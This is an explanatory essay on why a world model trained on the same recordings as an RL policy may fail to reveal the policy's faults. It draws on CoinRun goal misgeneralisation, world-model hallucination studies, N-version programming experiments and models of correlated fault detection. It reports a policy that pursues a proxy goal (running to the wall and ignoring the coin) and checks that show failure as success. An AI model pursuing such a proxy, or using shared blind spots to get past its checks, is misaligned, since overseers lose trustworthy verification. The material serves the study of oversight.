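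This stage is easy to test separately. The tester encodes the edited image, decodes it straight away and looks for the coin. If the coin is missing or has moved, there is no point in generating a rollout from that image.

### The dynamics model

Suppose the encoder preserves the coin. The dynamics model then has to predict what happens when the character jumps over it, but in the recordings no character ever gets past a coin or stands at an end wall with no coin.

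*CoinRun* (2023), a paper on preventing this fault in the game, reports that in one level, a policy trained in the usual way reached the end and then jumped up and down indefinitely, with the coin behind it on the left.

A world model could plausibly get this wrong in several ways. It could end the level at the wall, since every recorded arrival there did. It could draw a second coin there, or show the character picking up the first one instead of jumping over it. Any of these errors would make the policy's failure look like a success. They could also remove a useful clue. Trinh and colleagues found that their policy's uncertainty about its actions rose mostly after it reached the wall and no coin was there. A rollout that ends at the wall or supplies a coin would never include that situation.

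Hansen and Wang's other two kinds of hallucination arise at this stage. In scene-diverging hallucination, something physically impossible happens during a rollout, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point. They found this most often in states with little training data. In action-marginalised hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action. The equal-fit argument allows this when each situation appears with only one action.

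One test for ignored actions is to shuffle the actions between recordings and measure how much the prediction error grows. If it grows by a factor of less than 1.1, the actions count as ignored. The average factor was 1.59 on a sample of 10 familiar tasks but only 1.12 on the 10 new ones.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, studied the effect of unfamiliar objects on a real robot. In a toy kitchen, an arm had to move a green pepper from a cutting board to a pan. The researchers trained a world model on 500 trajectories, 200 from the robot's policy and 300 from random exploration. The pepper, the pan and a spoon varied in position or angle, and the world model predicted these scenes well. The researchers then added a delivery box, a kettle and a pressure cooker, none of which appeared in the training data.

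The new objects warped or disappeared, usually within the first four predicted steps. Familiar objects were affected too. In one rollout, the pepper vanished. In another, the world model showed success for a plan that in reality failed to pick up the pepper. In a third, the world model erased an obstacle, and the vision-language model choosing between plans accepted one that would have hit the obstacle.

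The dynamics model is the most likely source of the correlation. The encoder came from DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on other images, and Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned the decoder on 80 trajectories from the test kitchen with various distracting objects in view. Only the dynamics model depended entirely on the 500 original trajectories. A general-purpose encoder is therefore not enough to protect a world model whose dynamics are learned from narrow data.

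To fix this, Chen and colleagues painted the unfamiliar objects out of the starting image, ran the prediction, and pasted the objects back into the resulting video. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 70% and its collision rate fell from 40% to 10%, though with only 10 trials per method. This approach would not work for the coin, because the tester wants to know whether the character touches it, and a pasted-in coin cannot react to being touched. The lack of reaction didn't matter in the kitchen, because the robot was meant to avoid the added objects, so any overlap in the video was a reason to reject the plan.

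A misplaced coin also poses a different problem from an unknown kettle, because the model has seen thousands of coins and only the location is new. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that video models given a new case tended to imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Colour counted most towards closeness, followed by size, velocity and then shape. If a CoinRun world model behaves similarly, then when a character is near a coin, it might reproduce the recorded ending in which the character collects the coin. But the ranking does not include position, so it is hard to say whether the coin or its surroundings would matter more.

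*Video Generators are Robot Policies* (2025) describes a robot policy built on a video generator already trained on general video. The policy still performed well with objects of new shapes and colours, over 10 trials per task. Some of its failures on other changes, such as moving an object to a new place, came from unrealistic predicted videos, for example one in which the gripper knocked an object over. The generator's broader training may explain why this result differs from Chen and colleagues', but the two systems differ in many other ways.

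The tester can isolate the dynamics model by replacing the policy with two fixed lists of actions. One makes the character touch the coin, and the other makes it jump over the coin and continue to the wall. If both rollouts end the same way, the world model does not distinguish success from failure in that scene, whatever the policy does.

### The reward head

If the video is right, the reward head could still wrongly predict success at the wall. This error can be a matter of degree, because a trained model can rely partly on the true cause and partly on whatever accompanies it.

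Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models*, analyse this for linear models. In their introductory example, a model trained only on rainy days predicts that a car will slow down when the wipers are on. To put this in symbols, let x be the true cause of an outcome y, so that y = βx apart from noise. Let z be a spurious input that follows x closely in the training data, so that z = γx + e, where e is small. For any number λ, consider the predictor

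ŷ = (β − λγ)x + λz.

Substituting for z gives ŷ = βx + λe. When e is negligible, this fits the training data as well as the correct predictor βx does, whatever the value of λ. Outside the training data, z need not follow x, and the extra error is λ(z − γx). If neither input can exceed X_max in size, the error is at most

X_max |λ| (|γ| + 1),

plus the noise in y. Zhu and colleagues show that the bound rises by an amount of this form for each spurious input the model uses.

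The training method determines λ. Zhu and colleagues assume ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, and find that λ lies between −½ and ½ and is larger in magnitude when the correlation is tighter. With β = γ = 1 and a perfect correlation, their formula gives λ = ⅓. Let x be 1 when the character touches the coin, z be 1 when it is at the wall, and the reward be 1. A reward head of this kind would predict 0.67 for touching a coin in the middle and 0.33 for reaching a bare wall. The exact split depends on how the quantities are scaled, but partial credit is realistic. If the tester counts predictions above some threshold as successes, the threshold could determine whether the check catches the fault.

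Zhu and colleagues also bound the error in the total reward that a world model predicts for a policy. Part of this bound grows with the number of spurious inputs, counted over all the features that the model predicts, and with the strength of their correlations. Another part grows as the policy behaves less like the one that collected the data. The bound is a worst-case limit for linear models, so it cannot be used to predict the error of an image-based reward head. It does suggest that removing spurious inputs is safer than weakening them, because the strength of the correlations no longer matters once there are no spurious inputs.

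Training a reward head might also affect the rest of the world model, by making it represent mainly what predicts reward. Hansen and Wang tested this by continuing to train their model with and without a reward head whose errors also adjusted the dynamics model. The two versions predicted images about equally well, with average rollout gains of 3.14 and 3.01 decibels over simply repeating the last frame. Joint training with rewards apparently does little harm to image prediction overall, although a model could easily lose track of one small object without much change in an average over 200 tasks.

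The tester can examine the reward head without generating a rollout. The head should give a high score to an image of the character touching a coin away from the wall, and a low score to an image of the character at a wall with no coin. If the head needs several frames, short clips from a few specially built levels would be enough. If nobody can build such levels, a person or a separate model can score the video in place of the head, which removes this source of error but none of the earlier ones.

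### Signals that a rollout has gone wrong

Testing every part on every pair of features takes time, so an automatic warning would be useful. Hansen and Wang developed three, none of which needs labels or extra training. The first decodes a predicted code ẑ into an image, encodes the image again and measures the difference:

u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖.

The other two signals come from how their model generates each frame, which is by gradually removing random noise. One measures how much the prediction shifts between successive denoising steps. The other measures how much predictions vary across different starting noise, given the same past and action. Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the normal amount of motion.

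On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal's rank correlation with rollout quality had a magnitude of about 0.80, with higher signals going with worse rollouts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the signals scored between 0.87 and 0.89 at detecting ignored actions and between 0.92 and 0.94 at detecting diverging scenes. The amount of motion alone scored 0.93 for diverging scenes, so the signals added very little there.

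Hansen and Wang argue that thin data coverage is the main cause of all three kinds of hallucination. In four tasks they mapped, the first signal was highest in places that rarely appeared in the training data. Drawing training examples evenly from all tasks, instead of favouring tasks with long recordings, improved rollout quality by 0.88 decibels and made the model more sensitive to actions. Fine-tuning on 50 trajectories from each new task restored reconstruction quality to about 36 decibels when those trajectories came from varied or skilled behaviour. The number of frames recorded for a task predicted hallucination poorly, scoring 0.60 for ignored actions and 0.53 for diverging scenes, so hallucination evidently depends on which situations the frames cover.

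It is less clear that these signals would catch a misplaced coin. The first one compares a predicted code with a re-encoded version of itself, without using the original image. If the encoder has already replaced the unusual level with an ordinary one, the code looks normal and the signal may stay low. Predictions from different noise samples will also agree if the world model has confidently learned that the coin belongs at the wall. The first signal averaged 3.9 on the 10 new tasks and 1.3 on familiar ones, so it does rise when the whole scene is strange. Hansen and Wang did not test it on familiar scenes with a single object out of place.

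Chen and colleagues' method of finding unfamiliar objects is better suited to this case because it starts from the real image. They show a vision-language model the starting image and the fifth frame of the rollout and ask which objects have disappeared. This comparison could flag a coin that the world model has erased, as long as the coin should still be in view and the character has not yet reached it. It would not reveal that the reward head was predicting reward at the wall.

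Rejecting every unfamiliar situation is not a practical alternative. Chen and colleagues tried a method that relies on the world model only near its training data. It limited collisions to 10%, but the robot completed none of its 10 trials. A CoinRun checker that followed the same rule would skip levels with the coin in the middle, which are the ones that reveal the fault.

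## What N-version programming showed about separately built programs

Software engineers have long asked how often separately built systems make the same mistake. In N-version programming, N teams separately write programs from the same specification, a document that states what the program must do. All N programs run on every input, and the system acts on the answer most of them give. The teams share a specification much as a policy and a world model can share training data, and researchers have measured how often the teams' programs fail together.

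The idea dates back to at least 1834, when the science writer Dionysius Lardner advised having "separate and independent computers" (meaning people) repeat a calculation, preferably by different methods (quoted in Avizienis, 1990, in *Software Fault Tolerance*). Avizienis began developing the modern form at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1975. Hardware engineers already guarded against broken parts by running several copies of a circuit and taking a majority vote. Copying a program also copies its bugs, so different programmers must write each version.

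### The appeal of independence

Suppose three programs vote on each answer, and each program is wrong on one input in 1,000. The majority is wrong only when at least two programs fail on the same input. If the failures are independent and each program has failure rate p, this happens with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about three in a million. The voting system would then fail less than 1/300 as often as a single program.

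Some engineers also hoped to use independence to make testing easier. Working out the right answers for thousands of test inputs takes a lot of effort, so they proposed running two programs on all of them and accepting every answer on which the two agreed, as Knight and Leveson describe in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). A tester does something similar with a policy and a world model. Both methods miss mistakes that the two share, because matching answers are not checked further.

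Working systems already relied on pairs of separately built programs. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red when two programs disagreed. But according to Knight and Leveson, nobody had run an experiment designed to test whether such programs fail independently.

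### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same simple missile-defence program in Pascal. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks whether each of 15 conditions holds (for example, whether some points fit inside a circle of a given radius), and combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

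An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, and Knight and Leveson rewrote it to remove them. They told the students not to discuss the work. They accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests, because a shared set could have removed faults that the programs had in common. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program. They counted any discrepancy or crash as a failure.

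Individually, the programs were reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 tests, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Exactly two failed on 551 of these, and three on 343. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some overlap would happen by chance. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and failures are independent, the probabilities that no program fails and that exactly one does are

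P₀ = Π(1 − pᵢ) and P₁ = Σ pᵢ Π_{j≠i}(1 − pⱼ),

so the probability that two or more fail is P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁. For small failure rates this is nearly the sum of pᵢpⱼ over all pairs of programs, which equals ½[(Σpᵢ)² − Σpᵢ²]. The published failure counts add up to 18,962, so Σpᵢ is 0.018962, and the squares add up to 0.000104. That gives about 128 joint failures in a million tests, and the exact formula gives 127. A software-engineering blog post, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), also arrives at 127.

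Knight and Leveson reported the result as a z statistic, the number of standard deviations between the observed count K and the count expected in n tests:

z = (K − nP_more) / √(nP_more(1 − P_more)) = 100.51.

Solving this for the expected count gives about 126, so the two calculations agree to within one test. The programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

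Programs from different universities also failed on the same tests. Program 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 tests, and Program 20, written in Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently at their own rates, they would have shared about 0.3 failures on average.

If two of the 27 programs are chosen at random, one as the system under test and the other as its checker, the published counts give a miss probability of the kind defined earlier for a policy and its checker. Pairs of programs failed on the same test 4,550 times in total, or about 13 times for each of the 351 possible pairs. The average program failed 702 times. P(M | F), the chance that the checker fails on a test where the other program fails, is therefore about 13/702, or 1.8%, while P(M), its failure rate across all tests, is 0.07%. The weak form of the objection holds by a wide margin for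 these programs. The strong form does not, since the checker was right on about 98% of the tests that the other program got wrong. But program 20 failed on every test that program 8 failed, so as a checker for program 8 it could at best have revealed a failure by giving a different wrong answer.

### What the programmers had in common

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and by their preliminary count about half involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking the angle at one of them, but handled only one of the two possible angles, 0° and 180°. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed all 37 of those tests.

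Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that some programmers made equivalent logical errors, while others made apparently different errors that still caused failures on the same inputs. Certain special cases were hard to handle in several parts of the solution. The probability models of joint failure were developed to explain this observation.

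Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes another mechanism, which he calls error masking. In the missile task, many intermediate results feed into "or" operations. If any one of them is true, the output is true, so an error in another has no effect. Unrelated errors in two programs can therefore stay hidden on most inputs and appear together on the few where nothing masks them. Bishop's analysis suggests that masking could multiply joint failures by ten or even a hundred in this task, which would make the task close to a worst case. In theory, that is enough to explain the observed excess, but the shared mistakes show that masking was not the only cause.

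CoinRun is an extreme case of masking. As long as the coin is at the end wall, a policy or reward head that ignores coins looks correct. Moving the coin exposes both errors at once, so they coincide even if the two networks learned them separately.

### The dispute

Most of the criticism of the experiment came from Avizienis and his former students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them one at a time, somewhat heatedly.

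The main criticism of Knight and Leveson's experiment was that the students had not done N-version programming properly. Critics said that the students had no common development method and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. By then, Avizienis had an elaborate procedure that barred teams from communicating, sent all questions in writing to a coordinating team, and let the specification require different algorithms, languages and tools. Knight and Leveson replied that they had kept their programmers apart in the same way and answered questions by email, and that the 200 tests screened programs that the students had already tested. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one of the UCLA experiments, though they conceded that the UCLA test inputs may have been harder.

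Avizienis also called the task too small, because its specification was six pages long and the one in UCLA's latest study was 64. Knight and Leveson countered that the longer document specified the algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ. They answered the complaint about students by pointing out that UCLA had used students too. An Irvine participant with over ten years of professional programming experience wrote a program that failed on some of the same inputs as one by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

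The critics also cited a different result from UCLA, whose six programs contained very few identical faults. This is their weakest objection, because the UCLA group counted identical faults but did not test whether failures coincided, and different faults can cause failures on the same input. NASA later sponsored an experiment with 20 programs from four universities, using methods close to UCLA's, and the analysis again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

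Knight and Leveson were right about independence, which was all they had claimed. They limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied and did not say that N-version programming was useless. Their critics were right that careful work helps. According to Bishop, voting among three programs in the NASA experiment reduced the failure rate by an average factor of only four compared with a single program. A later flight-control project with stricter procedures and much heavier testing achieved a factor of about 13. Bishop attributes the larger reduction to better programs with fewer shared faults, but it is hard to say how much of that came from the rules for keeping teams apart and how much from the testing.

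### The same task, forty years later

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents instead of the original 27 human programmers. Coding agents are language models equipped to write, run and correct code. The researchers gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini, and asked each model for one version in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the others produced no program.

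| Per million tests | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs accepted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 127 | 115.36 |

The agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent (z = 29.20). The excess was far larger within each language. The 13 Pascal programs, for example, had 419 joint failures, compared with an expected 2.70.

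Varying the agent system or the language did little to make programs fail on different tests. The 21 programs that failed at least one test form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed exactly the same tests. This was true of 65% of pairs from the same agent system (34 of 52) and 55% of pairs from different systems (87 of 158). It was also true of 55% of pairs in different languages.

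Most of this comes from one geometry problem. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points. When the triangle has an obtuse angle, that circle is bigger than the smallest containing circle, whose diameter is the longest side, so those programs can report that the points do not fit when they do. The mistake was not universal, and none of the 11 accepted Codex programs failed any test.

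Ron and colleagues also took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs, 17,296 groups in all. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst group failed on 419 tests, against 10,469 for the worst single program. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is worth doing even though the failures are correlated.

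The average flatters voting somewhat. The worst program alone contributes 218 of the 387.44, and two sound partners easily outvote a program that is wrong by itself. Against the circle mistake, voting achieved much less. The published totals match a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 tests. The number of groups containing at least two of the 18 is then

C(18,2) × 30 + C(18,3) = 5,406,

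and 5,406 × 419 / 17,296 is 131, almost exactly the reported average. On this reading, a single program has the shared fault with probability 18/48, or 37.5%, and a group of three still fails because of it with probability 31%. Tripling the number of programs barely helped with the one mistake that many of them shared.

The same pattern shows that the fall from a tenfold excess to 3.7 is not evidence of greater independence. The excess counts tests, not how many programs fail on each. When calculated over every pair, P(M | F) is about 15% for the agents and 1.8% for the students, partly because so many of the agents' programs had only the shared fault. If a program has only the circle mistake, another program chosen at random has a 17/47 (36%) chance of having it too. If it does, the checker misses the fault on every test, so running more tests does not help. A shared blind spot in a policy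 and a world model would behave the same way, so the useful question is how likely the checker is to have the same fault, not how often it errs on an average input.

### A checker does not vote

A world model is used to reveal faults so that someone can fix them, which is easier than outvoting them. It is not another version of the policy and has no vote. Three programs that vote are certain to give the right answer only if at least two are fault-free. If an engineer compares the outputs of two programs and investigates any disagreement, only one needs to be fault-free. Bishop calculates that if half of all programs are fault-free, a random group of three has a fault-free majority 50% of the time, whereas a random pair has at least one fault-free program 75% of the time.

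How testers handle disagreements between versions can also affect how many faults they find. Researchers who compared three versions of a reactor protection program and investigated every discrepancy found 31 of 33 known faults. Another group, working with the missile programs, counted a fault as found only if a majority of versions correctly outvoted the faulty one, and it found 18 of 27. Bishop thinks the stricter rule partly explains the difference. A tester who uses several world models should therefore examine a rollout in which only one of them shows the policy failing, instead of accepting the majority's prediction.

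Unlike two versions of a program, which do the same job and should produce matching outputs, a policy and a world model have no outputs to match, so a person or a reward head has to judge the rollout. This is closer to recovery blocks, a rival technique that Avizienis describes. In that technique, a purpose-built acceptance test checks a program's output, and a backup program takes over if the output fails. An error that the test does not detect passes through.

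Because a policy and a world model do different jobs, different cases may be difficult for them. Jumping over a coin is easy for the CoinRun policy but new to a world model whose training data contains no example of it. We therefore can't assume that the 1.8% or the 15% applies to world models. The two experiments show that building programs separately does not by itself make their failures independent, and that the amount of overlap depends heavily on the task and the builders.

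### Hard cases and gaps in the specification

Two causes of joint failure need different remedies. Some cases are hard for everyone, and many programmers get them wrong even though the specification settles the right answer. In other cases, the specification itself is mistaken, ambiguous or incomplete.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the agents' errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this seems wrong for the circle mistake. A program has to determine whether three points fit in a circle, and many agents got the geometry wrong. The specification is ambiguous, however, in two conditions about angles. It doesn't say whether to measure the angle between 0° and 180° or to use the complementary angle, which can be larger. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it does with the rounding tolerance the specification prescribes, and some of the Gemini programs failed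 as a result.

Faults in the specification are harder to remove by testing than the programmers' own mistakes. Bishop cites an experiment with reactor software in which 12 of 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of them were specification faults. Testing had removed 84 of the programmers' 92 faults but only 2 of the 12 from the specification.

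For a policy and a world model trained from scratch, the recordings are the only specification of the task. If the coin never moves in them, the specification contains nothing about coins in other places, and building the two models separately does not fill that gap.

Building programs separately can still expose such a gap. In the reactor protection project, teams in England, Norway and Finland worked from the same requirements, and all the faults remaining in the finished programs came from omissions or ambiguities in that document. Five of these faults occurred in only one program, because the teams had read the document differently, and two occurred in two programs. When the teams filled a gap in different ways, comparing the programs exposed it. In CoinRun, a disagreement between a policy that has learned to run right and a reward head that has learned to detect the coin would expose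 the gap in the same way. If both have learned to treat the wall as the goal, the tester sees a perfect score, which is an example of what Bishop calls "high conformity to the wrong specification".

Programmers can ask what an unclear passage in the specification means, and in the NASA experiment each team asked about 150 questions on average. They also know things the specification leaves out, such as that coins in games are for collecting. A network trained only on CoinRun recordings has neither advantage, so it learns one interpretation of the recordings without any sign that another was possible.

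Several projects tried writing the specification more than once as a remedy. But Knight and Leveson point out that in one UCLA experiment the same person wrote all three specifications, in three different notations, so they were independent only in their syntax. A second batch of CoinRun recordings from the same level generator would also lack real independence from the first.

A tester who suspects a joint failure can separate the two causes by asking whether a careful person could work out what should happen from the recordings alone. Suppose a world model wrongly predicts how a cup tips when a gripper knocks it, even though the recordings show many cups tipping. A larger model or a different training method may correct the error, because the data contains the answer. The CoinRun recordings do not contain the answer, so correcting that failure requires information from outside them.

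## Calculating how many faults a correlated check leaves behind

A check that catches eight out of ten kinds of fault can still leave most of a policy's faults in place if the policy is most likely to have the two kinds that the check misses. Estimating how many faults a check leaves behind therefore requires both the probability that the policy has each fault and the probability that the check misses it. The method for combining these probabilities came from attempts to explain why separately written programs fail on the same inputs.

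### Why programs written in isolation fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers who write the same program without communicating. Let θ(x) be the proportion of their programs that fail on input x, which measures how difficult that input is. If X is an input drawn at random from those that arise in use, a randomly chosen program fails on it with probability E[θ(X)], where E is the average over inputs.

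Now choose two programs independently. On any particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x) whatever the other does, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var[θ(X)].

The second equality follows from the definition of variance. The squared average is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent, and the variance is how much that figure underestimates the true probability. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if every input that arises in use is equally difficult. Otherwise, two programs written in complete isolation fail together more often than the squared average implies.

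When one program fails on an input, that is evidence that the input was hard, so the other program is more likely to have failed too. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally common. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

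The discrepancy is much larger when failures are concentrated on a few inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example with five inputs. One of them makes up 99% of use, and no program fails on it. On the other four, the difficulty ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. An average program fails 0.58% of the time, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time. They actually fail together 0.37% of the time, so when one program fails, the other also fails in 64% of cases (0.37/0.58). The 1.8% worked out earlier for the students' missile programs estimates the same quantity.

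Eckhardt and Lee point out that a low failure rate therefore doesn't show that programs fail independently. In another of their calculations, all programs handle about 99% of inputs correctly, and on each remaining input between 1% and 10% of programs fail. The average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would fail less than once in a billion inputs, but with these correlated failures it takes 17 programs to reach that level.

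The same reasoning applies to networks that differ only in their random seeds, where θ(x) is the share of training runs whose network fails on x. But a policy and a world model are different kinds of network with different tasks, so this case requires a more general formula.

### Different methods, different difficulties

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two programs come from different development methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the probability of joint failure becomes

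P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X) θ_B(X)] = E[θ_A(X)] E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Forced diversity, the deliberate use of different methods so that different inputs are hard for each, could therefore do better than independence.

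For a policy and its checker, x is a kind of situation. θ_A(x) is the chance that a policy trained on the recordings handles it wrongly, and θ_B(x) is the chance that a world model trained on the same recordings gets it wrong in a way that would hide the policy's mistake. The weak form of the objection is that θ_A and θ_B have positive covariance. In CoinRun, a coin in the middle of the level plausibly raises both probabilities. Situations that are easy for the policy and hard for the world model lower the covariance. The formula also requires the two systems' errors to be independent within each kind of situation. This is reasonable if their training runs use separate random seeds, because θ_A and θ_B already include the effect of the shared data.

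Evidence for negative covariance is scarce. According to the review by Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment on planting errors in programs. The reviewers call the negative case contrived. Detecting it also required 13 programs made by one method and 29 made by the other, more than any ordinary project would have.

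The value of a second method depends on its reliability as well as its covariance with the first. According to the review, a method that fails on quite different inputs can still make a poor partner if its programs are so unreliable that they often fail on the first method's hard inputs too. A tester choosing a second checker faces the same trade-off between how good it is and how different it is.

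Both models give averages over all the programs that might have been written. Two particular programs that fail on entirely separate inputs never fail together, even if most pairs from the same population do. A tester's one policy and one world model may therefore do better or worse than the average these formulas give.

### From hard inputs to missed faults

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to checks. It replaces inputs with faults and considers how hard each fault is to find.

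Suppose there are n possible faults. The policy has fault i with probability pᵢ, and the check misses that fault with probability mᵢ. For the CoinRun fault of running right instead of seeking the coin, p is the share of policy training runs that produce the fault, and m is the share of checks, each with a newly trained world model, that fail to reveal it. In the earlier chain of four steps, each with a 90% chance of succeeding, m is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

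A fault survives if it is present and the check misses it, which has probability pᵢmᵢ. Adding these up gives

expected faults left = Σ pᵢmᵢ.

The sum is correct even if some faults tend to occur together, because expected values add regardless. But it assumes that the developers fix every fault the check finds and add no new ones.

It is tempting to take a shortcut and multiply the expected number of faults by the check's average miss rate. With p̄ and m̄ as the plain averages over the list, the correct sum is

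Σ pᵢmᵢ = n p̄ m̄ + n Cov(p, m),

and the shortcut drops the last term. A benchmark that planted each kind of fault once and counted the misses would measure m̄, so it would give the right answer only if the covariance were zero. The average that does work gives each fault a weight wᵢ = pᵢ / Σp, so that likely faults count for more.

Shared data makes this covariance positive, because p and m are both higher for faults that stem from features the recordings fail to separate.

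A similar term appears when a tester uses two checks, with miss probabilities aᵢ and bᵢ. If their misses are independent for each fault, a randomly chosen fault survives both with probability

Σ wᵢaᵢbᵢ = (Σ wᵢaᵢ)(Σ wᵢbᵢ) + Cov(a, b),

where the covariance also uses the weights w. Using the same check twice makes a and b equal, so the covariance becomes a variance and cannot be negative. The second run will then find fewer faults than independence predicts, because the faults left over from the first run are mostly the ones that this check finds hard.

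### Planted faults in railway signalling programs

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with an earlier experiment. Psychologists planted eight faults in each of two simulated railway-signalling programs, choosing faults of kinds they had seen at real contractors. They trained some computer science students to find faults by reading the code (checkers) and others to find them by running it (testers). The results cover 27 checkers and 36 testers. For each fault, the share of people who missed it is an estimate of m.

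The table gives the average share of faults missed. The figures for pairs come from the model, on the assumption that two people miss any given fault independently of each other.

| Who looks for faults | Program 1 | Program 2 | Both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% | 42.6% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
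| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |
| One of each, if their misses were independent overall | 19.4% | 21.7% | 20.6% |

Testers were worse than checkers at finding faults, but replacing the second checker with a tester still reduced the share of missed faults from 24.4% to 18.9%. In Program 2, the combination missed fewer faults than it would have if the two groups' misses were independent, because the groups tended to miss different faults. For example, 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers missed one fault, while 28% of testers and 81% of checkers missed another. In Program 1, the covariance between the two groups' miss rates was slightly positive. With only eight faults in each program, the difference between the programs may be due to chance.

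The experiment also suggests a practical way to estimate m. In real projects each particular fault turns up too rarely to give a miss rate, but groups of similar faults may turn up often enough. Four of the 16 planted faults involved labels for sections of a train's route. Checkers missed 70% of these and testers missed 29%. For the other faults, checkers missed 33% and testers missed 55%. Using only these four averages, the model predicts that one checker and one tester together miss 18.8% of faults, compared with 18.9% in the full data. For two checkers it predicts 20.7%, compared with 24.4% in the full data. Group averages hide the variation within each group, which makes repeating a check look more effective than it is.

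The best combination also depends on p. The group averages imply that if half of a new program's faults involved route labels, two testers would miss 19.2% of its faults and a mixed pair 19.4%, even though the two methods' difficulties are negatively correlated. The experiment measured m, but it cannot show how common such faults are, because the psychologists fixed p when they chose which faults to plant.

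### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a tester lists ten possible faults. For eight of them, the recordings include plenty of separating data, so the policy has each fault with probability 0.05. For the other two, the recordings contain no separating data, and the policy has each fault with probability 0.5. The expected number of faults is 8 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.4, of which 1.0 comes from the two faults with no separating data.

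A world model trained on the same recordings misses each of the eight with probability 0.1 and each of the two hidden faults with probability 0.95. It leaves

8 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.04 + 0.95 = 0.99

faults. Its plain average miss rate is only 0.27, and multiplying this by 1.4 predicts 0.38. The covariance term accounts for the missing 0.61. Weighted by p, the miss rate is 0.71.

| Check | m for the eight faults | m for the two hidden faults | Expected faults left |
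|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Same-data world model | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Same-data world model, run twice | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| New architecture, same data | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Same-data world model and new architecture | 0.005 | 0.855 | 0.86 |
| Weaker checker, other data | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Same-data world model and weaker checker | 0.03 | 0.285 | 0.30 |

The new architecture is better than the original world model on every fault, but it leaves more than twice as many faults behind as the weaker checker trained on other data. Most of the faults it leaves are ones that the recordings don't show, and on those it is barely better than the original world model.

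In the third row, running the check twice means training a second copy of the world model with a new seed and searching again. Generating more rollouts in the first copy would probably help less, because that copy would still have any mistakes it learned. The last row assumes that the two checkers' misses are independent for each fault. If the weaker checker tends to miss the same hidden faults as the world model for some other reason, such as both having trouble with small objects, more than 0.30 will remain.

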